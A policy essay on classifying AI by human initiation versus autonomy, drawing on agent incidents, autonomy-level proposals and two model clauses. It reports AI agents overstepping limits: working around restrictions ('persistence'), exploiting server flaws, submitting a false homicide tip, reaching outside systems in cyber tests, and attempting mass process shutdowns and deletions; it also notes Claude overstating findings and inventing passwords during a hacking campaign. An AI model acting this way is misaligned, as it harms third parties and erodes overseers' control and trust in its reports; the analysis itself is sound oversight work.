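Uplift trials test this objection directly, because the comparison group already has search engines, online textbooks and videos. A ratio of 1 would mean that AI adds nothing to these. The main Active Site result is compatible with a ratio of 1, so the objection was a reasonable description of what novices could achieve at the bench with mid-2025 models. It fits the planning results much less well. Experts rated Mythos Preview's help with weapons on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 meant no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search. The median score was 2, for specific information that saves an expert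 meaningful time.

Unlike a textbook, a chatbot can also advise a user on their own failed attempt. Its advice may be wrong, as it often was in the Active Site trial, but a developer can correct those errors for every user at once by releasing a better model.

The objection is based on a real problem. Anthropic accepts that its safeguards will block some harmless requests, and a student who gets no answer from a chatbot may soon find it in a library. SB 53's exclusion for information available elsewhere could limit this problem, and uplift trials could measure how much a model's help adds to such information.

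## AI agents that a person started but did not steer

Volunteers in the Active Site laboratory trial sent their AI models an average of 23 prompts a day, so they had many chances to change course. An AI agent can take thousands of actions after a single instruction. A rule based on whether a person started the AI would put both uses in the same class. That class would also include a wide range of incidents from 2025 and 2026. In one, the people who started the agent wanted it to do harm. In others, employees began ordinary tasks and the agent did things nobody had asked for.

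### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its programming tool, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attempts against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The company confirmed that a handful of these attempts succeeded. In the accompanying announcement, it attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

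People chose the targets and built the software that assigned the tasks. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit those weaknesses, collected passwords and sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to breaking in, and which data to take.

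The report gives timings for two typical stretches of work. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and people for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and people for five to twenty minutes. If Claude's shortest time in each range goes with people's shortest, and the longest with the longest, Claude worked 18 to 30 minutes for each minute a person worked. People would then account for 3% to 5% of the time, less than the 10% to 20% of total effort that Anthropic attributes to them. The rest of their share was probably choosing targets and setting up the software.

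People saw even less than these ratios suggest. At the busiest times, Claude made several requests a second. Even two a second adds up to 1,200 in ten minutes, more than anyone could examine in a ten-minute review.

Outside experts were sceptical. In *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), security researcher Dan Tentler told Ars Technica that it was hard to believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated the 80% to 90% figure. Its report also omits technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, that other companies could use to look for the same attackers. The day after publication, the company corrected its announcement's claim that requests peaked at thousands per second.

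Another reason for caution is that part of the AI's large share of the work was worthless. According to the report, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented passwords, so the hackers had to check its results.

But the problem with using human initiation as the test does not depend on the AI's exact share of the work. If the AI had done only half, people would still have started every intrusion, and the campaign would still count as assistance under the rule.

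The hackers chose to attack, so looking at who started an attack is still a reasonable way to decide whom to prosecute. But it does little to help a developer decide which models to test for the ability to carry out an intrusion.

Human oversight is not a safe substitute either, although it carries weight in California's legal definition of unsupervised conduct. The hackers supervised Claude at the moments that mattered to them, and they made the attack work better by catching passwords that Claude had invented.

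### Ordinary tasks on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, covers actions that Claude took during tests and in the company's own work, when nobody was attacking anyone. In some cases Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, or submitted a sensitive form on a real website. In others it reached data that required an access token or a fee, or got around limits on its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

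The case that drew the most attention began on 18 July. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips about open murder cases. Claude filled in the site's tip form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area" and leaving the name and contact fields blank, as Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports.

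The consequences were small. Police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam. It had gone no further. If it had looked more convincing, a detective might have spent days on it, or a family might have heard of a witness who didn't exist.

The model's instruction was to perform tasks on pages that nobody had checked. PyTorchKR's Korean summary of the report (2026) relays Anthropic's view that clearer limits on targets, permitted actions and network access might have prevented some of the failures. The company added that it also needs other defences because people give agents vague tasks every day. That seems right, since no instruction can name every form on the internet that an agent should leave alone. A developer can instead withhold the ability to submit forms.

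Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. This complicates any rule that relies on the opening instruction, because the instruction describes what the person wants, and the behaviour arises when the agent can't do that by permitted means.

### How long it took anyone to notice

A driver feels a false activation of AEB at once, even if the driver misunderstands it, as in the Paris crash. The Philadelphia police, by contrast, did not know about Claude's tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Claude had sent the tip 81 days earlier.

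Other incidents stayed hidden for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model wrote and did. The search missed some transcripts, and the company did not find the fourth case, which dated from January, until August 2026.

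Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude's review of those found the same four cases again and nothing else as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the 9.2 million would need about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 working years. At this scale, people need other software to choose which parts of an agent's work they review.

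These agents had an internet connection by mistake, but a deliberate connection can cause similar trouble. The UK's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had switched on internet access, as was its normal practice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that in 9 of the 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's intended scope that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer enables internet access by default. These runs are weak evidence of how often customers would see such behaviour, because the task was to break into something and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

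### What the company and the police did

Anthropic notified each public agency involved and briefed the White House on those cases. It considered the incidents in the October report much less severe than the four break-ins and described their real-world impact as minimal. It is also changing its model training to make such behaviour less likely.

Anthropic's most drastic step was to switch off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Sizov (2026) reports on the Ukrainian site InternetUA that access will stay off until the company is confident it can monitor and control its agents. According to Sizov, Anthropic itself says its alignment training is not yet good enough for skills such as searching and using a computer. Customers pay for these skills, and most of them will not cut their agents off from the web.

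The police were more concerned about the delay than about the tip's limited effect. One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that they called the time taken to detect and report the tip "unacceptable". The department said in a statement that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Rosenberg's *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that its officials also met Anthropic's representatives.

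### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission may soon test whether the EU's AI Act covers incidents like these. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as December 2026, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report published on 4 December. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Since August, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

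By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they test and contain their models. The Next Web, in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026), adds that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. That makes sense inside a laboratory, since a developer must be able to experiment with a model before it can show that the model is safe.

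Under the same provision, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that it never intended to test in the real world, and that a faulty connection doesn't turn a simulation into a real-world test. That reading is reasonable, but it would oddly exempt a developer that let an agent onto the internet by accident while requiring one that tested there openly to follow the Act.

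The exemption is also harder to claim for a model already on sale. Claude Haiku 4.5 had been available to customers for about nine months when it sent the tip to Philadelphia. These arguments depend on the model's stage of development and where the agent acted, not on who gave the agent its task.

### How far one instruction reaches

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon, the length of task it completes successfully half the time. Task length is the number of hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reports that public models now reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. In March 2025, the figure was about one hour.

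To find a time horizon, METR compares how long people take on each task with how often the model succeeds, and fits a curve. A simple form of such a curve is:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. P is one half when t equals h. If β is set to 1 for illustration, a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a skilled person 6.75 hours, but would reach 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. An agent can therefore attempt many tasks that its user cannot safely leave unchecked.

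The 27-hour figure measures how long the work takes a human, and the agent may need much less time, or more. Most of METR's tasks involve software, and the figure comes from tasks with answers that a grader can check. Someone's tax affairs or a dispute with a landlord may be harder for an agent because the goal is less clear and other people respond. The figure also doesn't show whether the agent did anything improper while reaching the right answer.

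Still, the figure lets us compare an instruction with a press of the brake pedal. Brake assist acts only until the car stops, which takes 2.8 seconds from 100 km/h at a deceleration of 10 m/s². Its strength is also limited by tyre grip in both categories and by the fivefold cap in category A.

If a user takes one minute to describe a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours, the ratio of work to instruction is 1,620 to 1. This ratio is not directly comparable to the brake's, which multiplies force rather than time. The more important difference is that the brake's limit stays the same, while METR estimates that AI agents' time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow roughly tenfold a year. A legislator who set a maximum ratio for AI agents today would probably have to revise it before the law took effect.

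### What a classifier would need to know

The incidents differ from brake assist in ways that a regulator could record without asking who started the system.

| | Brake assist | Espionage campaign | False tip in Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work between human decisions | A few seconds of braking | Up to several hours | Apparently the whole task |
| What the system could reach | The car's brakes | Networks of about 30 organisations, if it could break in | Forms on randomly chosen web pages |
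| Whether anyone could undo the result | Mostly; the driver can release the pedal and drive on | No, once the hackers had copied the data | Yes, by discarding the tip |
| Whether a person could notice in time | Yes, the driver feels the braking | Anthropic noticed, but after some damage | Not in practice; Anthropic told the police 81 days later |

The number of steps that nobody reviews matters because small risks add up. If each step has a probability p of an unwanted action, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 10,000, that is about 1% after 100 steps, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. Real steps are not independent, and agents' tendency to keep trying when blocked suggests that the danger is concentrated where they meet obstacles. One review at that point may therefore be more useful than a hundred at regular intervals.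 A developer could also lower the reported count by bundling many commands into one "step".

Permissions are easier to check in advance. Before an agent runs, its developer or user can list the accounts, websites and tools it may use, and an inspector can compare the list with the task. For example, an agent that summarises web pages does not need to submit forms. But the list has to be accurate, and in the misconfigured tests it would have wrongly shown that the agents had no internet access.

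Whether an agent's action can be undone depends on what it does with its permissions. A bank may be able to recall a mistaken payment, but nobody can make a stolen document secret again. A regulator could leave an agent more freedom where its mistakes are easy to correct and require a person's approval just before any action that would be hard to undo.

Whether a person can notice a problem in time also depends on the other facts. Detecting the problem and reacting to it must together take less time than the harm takes to become permanent. Even a complete log of an agent's actions can't help anyone prevent permanent harm in July if nobody reads it until autumn.

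For the espionage campaign, the regulator would also have to ask who could notice what Claude was doing. The hackers knew and did not want to stop it. Only the targets and Anthropic had a reason to intervene, and neither took part in the four to six decisions that steered each attack.

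## Proposals to regulate AI by its degree of autonomy

Several researchers and public bodies want stricter rules for AI systems that work with less human involvement. Their proposals come close to separating assistance from autonomous action. But under most of them, the rules would depend mainly on what people do while a system is working, and little on who started it.

### Five roles for the user

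*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each named after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user, with help on request | Control everything |
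| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edit the agent's work or take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Mostly the agent | Give feedback, pause the agent, ask for changes |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Approve important actions and supply things like passwords |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Read the logs or switch the agent off |

In the main example, a user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since 2022, and the request is the same at every level of autonomy. At level 1 the user finds reports and analyses data, while the agent suggests search terms and completes lines of code. At level 5 the agent does all the research and delivers a finished report. The model and its tools also stay the same, because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is.

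Human initiation doesn't distinguish these levels. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, so an agent at any level has a user who started it. That user may be another AI agent, as when a chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. AEB has no obvious place on the scale, since nobody asks it to brake.

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these. To find an agent's level, evaluators could run it alone on a set of tasks, then add human help in stages until it reached a chosen success rate. The least help it needed to reach that rate would determine its level.

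That test partly measures skill. An agent that stops to ask permission will fail without a user, but so will an agent that is bad at the tasks, and both could receive a low autonomy level. A regulator would need to know why the agent failed, because an incompetent agent may still act without asking anyone.

### Limits on the most autonomous systems

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that developers should stop short of full autonomy. They rank systems by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the program only displays what the model writes. At higher levels, the model chooses which tool to use and, higher still, whether to continue to another step. At the top, it writes and runs its own code "beyond predefined constraints". In their view, risks to people grow as users give up control, because errors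 build up over many steps and a system free to run any code could override its users. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, which leave people some control.

Coding agents now routinely write and run code, so whether one is fully autonomous by this definition depends largely on what counts as a constraint. An agent confined to a test environment probably isn't, while the same agent with unrestricted internet access might be. Even the example program for the highest level begins with a user's request. Mitchell and colleagues also observe that agents offer more assistance as they become more autonomous, so a law that treats assistance and autonomy as opposites would misdescribe many agents.

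Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute is most concerned about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. In *Keep The Future Human*, a 2025 essay, he proposes strict liability for developers of systems that rate highly on all three, which would make them pay for harm even if they had been careful. He also calls for governments to track and cap the computation that AI systems use. He considers systems that are autonomous but not general to be among the least problematic. AEB is one such system, since it acts by itself but can only brake.

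In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, Aguirre said that today's AI systems mostly "sit there until you ask them to do something". A coding agent also waits for a human to give it an instruction, but it may then work for hours. Frontier models are already general and highly capable, so autonomy would largely decide which of their developers faced strict liability. A company could avoid strict liability by selling only a chat assistant, even one that gave expert help with a pathogen, although the cap on computation would still apply.

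In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a non-agentic "Scientist AI", which could, for example, help researchers build more intelligent systems safely. They would keep it from developing goals by giving it a training objective that does not depend on interacting with the world, or by restricting it to hypothetical questions. This could reduce the risk of losing control of an AI system. It would do less to prevent misuse, because a system without goals could still answer a poisoner's question, and AI has already improved volunteers' written plans for biological weapons.

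### Official guidance on agents

In January 2026, Singapore launched guidance for organisations that use AI agents. The ministry's press release, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), described it as the first of its kind. The current version from the country's media and technology regulator, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools let it reach and change) from its autonomy (how far it decides its own steps).

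In this framework, mistakes are more likely when an agent has more autonomy and more serious when its actions can't be reversed. An agent can move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't recall an email that a customer has read. IMDA recommends human approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

One of its case studies describes Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles employees' IT requests. Dayos rated each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent resolves about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

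Employees start all of these requests, so the three tiers can't be based on whether a human initiated the action. Reversibility can be hard to judge, though. Dayos treats a password reset as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, the company can't take back any files the impostor copies.

ExxonMobil staff describe a similar system in *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which rates what an agent can do separately from what the company allows it to do. The paper treats a coding agent's changes as reversible when the agent saves them to a system that keeps earlier versions, but it treats commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.

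Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published interim guidance in August 2026. It advised organisations to decide first how much autonomy an agent needs, strengthen controls as autonomy grows, and not rely on the model's built-in safety features (Heaton, 2026, *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*). In November, four British regulators urged companies launching personal agents to talk to them early. The regulators had already pointed out that existing law applies to agents (Loosemore, 2026, *Latest Agentic Score*). The Financial Conduct Authority then set out its expectations for agents in financial services in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026).

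### Comparisons with cars

Writers who compare AI with cars usually start with self-driving. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, includes a scale that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted from the levels of driving automation. The scale runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs every task without oversight. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that companies build in-house, uses Feng's levels but cites the driving levels as proof that such a scale can support regulation. *Relational Archetypes* (2026) compares how people interact with autonomous vehicles and with AI agents.

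None of these works appears to compare brake assist with AEB, and the comparison seems to be new. The driving scale may be part of the reason. It puts cars with either feature at level 0 if they have no other automation, so anyone who borrows the scale loses the distinction between the two features.

*Mind The Gap* (2026), a legal critique, rejects levels of autonomy altogether. It argues that such levels place a chatbot and an agent with access to other systems on one spectrum and distinguish them only by how much a human is present, although the two differ in structure. The Geneva regulations avoid that problem by defining two functions and setting tests for each.

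### The case for a line at human initiation

A legislator could reasonably argue for copying the Geneva approach. When a product acts only on request, a court can usually find the person who made the request and ask what they wanted. That person is also well placed to correct a mistake. At the lowest level of ExxonMobil's scheme, an agent works only when a person calls on it and does one small task at a time. Zheng and colleagues point out that an error then affects only that task, and the person who started it can correct it.

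Mistakes also accumulate more slowly when a person has to request each action. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a person who makes 200 requests a day, each leading to one action, will encounter a harmful one about every five days. An agent that takes two actions a second will take a harmful one about every eight minutes.

The line would also be fairly easy to test. An inspector could install a product, leave it alone and see whether it did anything. It is much harder to find out how well users understand what they approve.

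But these advantages depend on each request leading to only a little work. If someone gives an agent a task that lasts all night, a court can still identify that person, but the mistakes come as fast as the agent works. An inspector who has watched the agent wait for an instruction also knows almost nothing about what it will do once it gets one.

### Adding a click to avoid the rule

A developer could turn most autonomous products into assisting ones by adding a start button. Feng and colleagues explain why this would hardly change the risk. An agent that needs only a simple approval to earn money is about as dangerous as one that can earn it entirely by itself. The SCHUFA judgment dealt with a similar problem, in which a bank formally made the decision but an automated score largely determined it.

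The law could count a click as approval only if the person had a real opportunity to refuse. IMDA suggests that organisations track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. A low rejection rate may mean that people approve everything without looking, or that the agent rarely proposes anything bad. A regulator can't tell which from the rate alone, but a test with planted errors would help.

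### How carefully users approve

Anthropic has run such a test on Claude Code, which until August 2026 normally asked users to approve its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone does not prove that users were careless.

The company then hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. At one point in each session, an approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. An automated check judged the same commands. In the table below, the figures 137, 110, 116 and 910 are derived by subtraction from Anthropic's published numbers.

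| | Tester rejected the command | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the automated check caught 89%. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers also became less careful during a session, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

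People may be more careful with their own projects than in a paid study. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers let it work without interruption. It published no figure for how often the check blocks harmless commands, which is one of the two ways the check can go wrong. Even so, the gap is so large that a law could hardly rely on a person approving every command.

Users seem to pay attention to larger questions, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users approve all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by the time they have completed 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for newer users. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong,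 although they may also be attempting harder tasks.

Anthropic argues that laws should not require a person to approve every action, and that being in a position to intervene matters more. It estimated that 0.8% of actions by agents using its models through its programming interface were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 500 actions and asked only before the irreversible ones would ask four times. Users might consider four requests as carefully as they consider plans. The estimate is rough because Claude classified each action without seeing the whole task. Some agents will also take far more irreversible actions than others.

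### Why tools become agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a distinction between tools and agents in his 2012 *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He wrote that both kinds of software calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but a tool then explains the result to a person, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps is a tool in this sense because it scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore.

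Karnofsky thought that even a very intelligent AI could work this way and would be much safer because it would have no reason to deceive its user. If the calculation is a separate step in the program, a developer can leave out the instruction to act, but can also easily add it.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the writer Gwern, predicts that developers will add it. People want to arrive at their destination, and directions are only a means to that. A human who has to approve each step also limits how fast the work can go. If approvals take up a share h of the total time, then however fast the software becomes, the speed-up can never exceed:

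maximum speed-up = 1 / h

If human review takes 30 minutes of a one-hour task, faster software can at most double the speed of the work. As the software improves, review takes up a larger share of the total time, and the company has a stronger reason to remove it.

Gwern adds that agents will become more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to study or which experiment to run can learn more from the same effort. An agent can also do whatever a tool can, since it can choose just to answer. People who check a tool's answers tend to check less as they come to trust it, so keeping a person involved may not preserve much safety.

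Programming has mostly developed as Gwern predicted. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, Anthropic found that the share of projects with signs of coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. In August 2026, the company began replacing user approval of each action in Claude Code with the automated check by default on most individual and team plans. Among business customers, users of this mode complete about 25% more code changes, though more productive programmers may have been more likely to choose it.

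Karnofsky anticipated that people might build agents to gain power over rivals, and replied that the answer would be security measures to stop them from launching unsafe ones. If companies have strong commercial reasons to turn tools into agents, stricter duties for agents might similarly make them hesitate. A rule based on whether a human initiates the action would not have that effect, because a company could turn its tool into an agent and keep the lighter treatment as long as the agent waited for a request.

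### One model at several levels of autonomy

The same frontier model can power a chat assistant and an agent, so a law that classified models by whether a human initiates their actions would have to put it in both classes. Because autonomy, as Anthropic describes it, emerges from the model, the user and the product together, tests of a model before release can't fully establish how autonomously it will work. ExxonMobil's scheme treats a model's abilities as an upper limit on its autonomy, and the company may give a highly capable agent very little freedom.

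A rule on deployed products would be more workable. The company offering a product knows which tools it includes, what permissions it has and when it stops for user input. An inspector can examine these, much as an authority tests a braking system installed in a car.

Users can change how autonomously a product acts. A Claude Code user can press two keys to switch from approving actions themselves to relying on an automated check. Another setting skips permission requests, and Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with that setting on. One product could therefore move between legal classes several times in an afternoon.

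A regulator could classify each product by the most permissive autonomy setting it offers. Feng's certificates would work similarly, since they state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Some companies would face stricter duties because of a setting few of their customers used, but they could avoid those duties by removing it.

Rules on models would still be necessary for dangers that do not depend on the product, such as expert help with a chemical weapon.

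### Two model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations and do not come from any bill. In both, an "action" means a change to something outside the product, such as a file, an account or a machine. Clause A depends on who starts the action:

> A provider must test an AI product before release, record its actions and report serious incidents. These duties do not apply to a product that acts only when a person asks it to.

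Clause B depends on unreviewed steps and reversibility:

> If an AI product can take more than 20 actions in a row without human review, or any action that nobody can promptly undo, the provider must test the product before release, record its actions and report serious incidents. The product must get a person's approval before taking an action that nobody can promptly undo, unless waiting would probably do more harm than acting wrongly.

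The number 20 is arbitrary, and a real law would need evidence for its choice. Three products show how the clauses differ.

| Product | Clause A | Clause B |
|---|---|---|
| Code-completion tool | Exempt | Exempt |
| Overnight coding agent | Exempt | Covered; needs approval for irreversible actions |
| Automatic intrusion blocker | Covered | Covered; can usually block without approval |

A code-completion tool suggests the next few lines as a programmer types. A suggestion changes nothing until the programmer accepts it, and the programmer can delete it afterwards. Both clauses exempt the tool, but clause A does so only because of how it defines an action. The suggestions appear without a request, so a broader definition would have brought one of the mildest AI products under the stricter rules.

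The second product resembles the agents that Nuro, a self-driving technology company, runs overnight. According to Anthropic, these agents try to improve scores on Nuro's tests and prepare code changes for review by morning. Clause A exempts such an agent because an engineer gave it the task, but Clause B covers it because it will take far more than 20 actions before anyone checks its work. If it can change only its own copy of the code, it can work all night without asking for approval.

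Approval would matter if the agent could also reach live systems. In one long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. It also prepared deletions that would have destroyed training work in progress on hundreds of AI chips. An automated check stopped it. Under clause B, an overnight agent would have to wait for someone to approve such a step, so a company would probably do better to withhold the permission until morning.

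An intrusion blocker monitors a network and cuts off connections that look like attacks. Nobody asks it to block a particular connection, so clause A regulates it while exempting the coding agent. But the blocker protects people by acting quickly, and a rule that required approval for every autonomous action would make it nearly useless. If an attacker's software sends two requests a second and an administrator takes five minutes to respond, waiting for approval would allow 600 more requests.

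Clause B still requires testing, which is reasonable because a blocker can also be wrong. Suppose it checks a million connections a day, ten of which are attacks. If it catches nine of the attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other connections, it will cut off about 1,000 harmless connections a day. An administrator can usually restore them quickly, so the blocker does not need approval each time. Regulation 152 treats AEB in much the same way. It requires tests of the system and evidence on false activations, but lets the car brake without the driver's permission.

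Claude Code's automated check is also a kind of blocker. If a company sold such a check separately, clause A would regulate the check but exempt the agent it guards.

Clause B is harder to apply than clause A. Restoring a hospital's connection may take a minute, but a doctor may have missed an urgent test result in the meantime. The provider would have to judge such consequences in advance, for customers whose systems it may not know well. Human review would also need to meet a minimum standard. Otherwise, a provider could satisfy the clause with the kind of approval request that Anthropic's testers nearly always accepted.

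Neither clause covers a chatbot that explains how to make a pathogen, because the chatbot changes nothing outside the conversation. Clause B would therefore have to work alongside a law such as California's SB 53.
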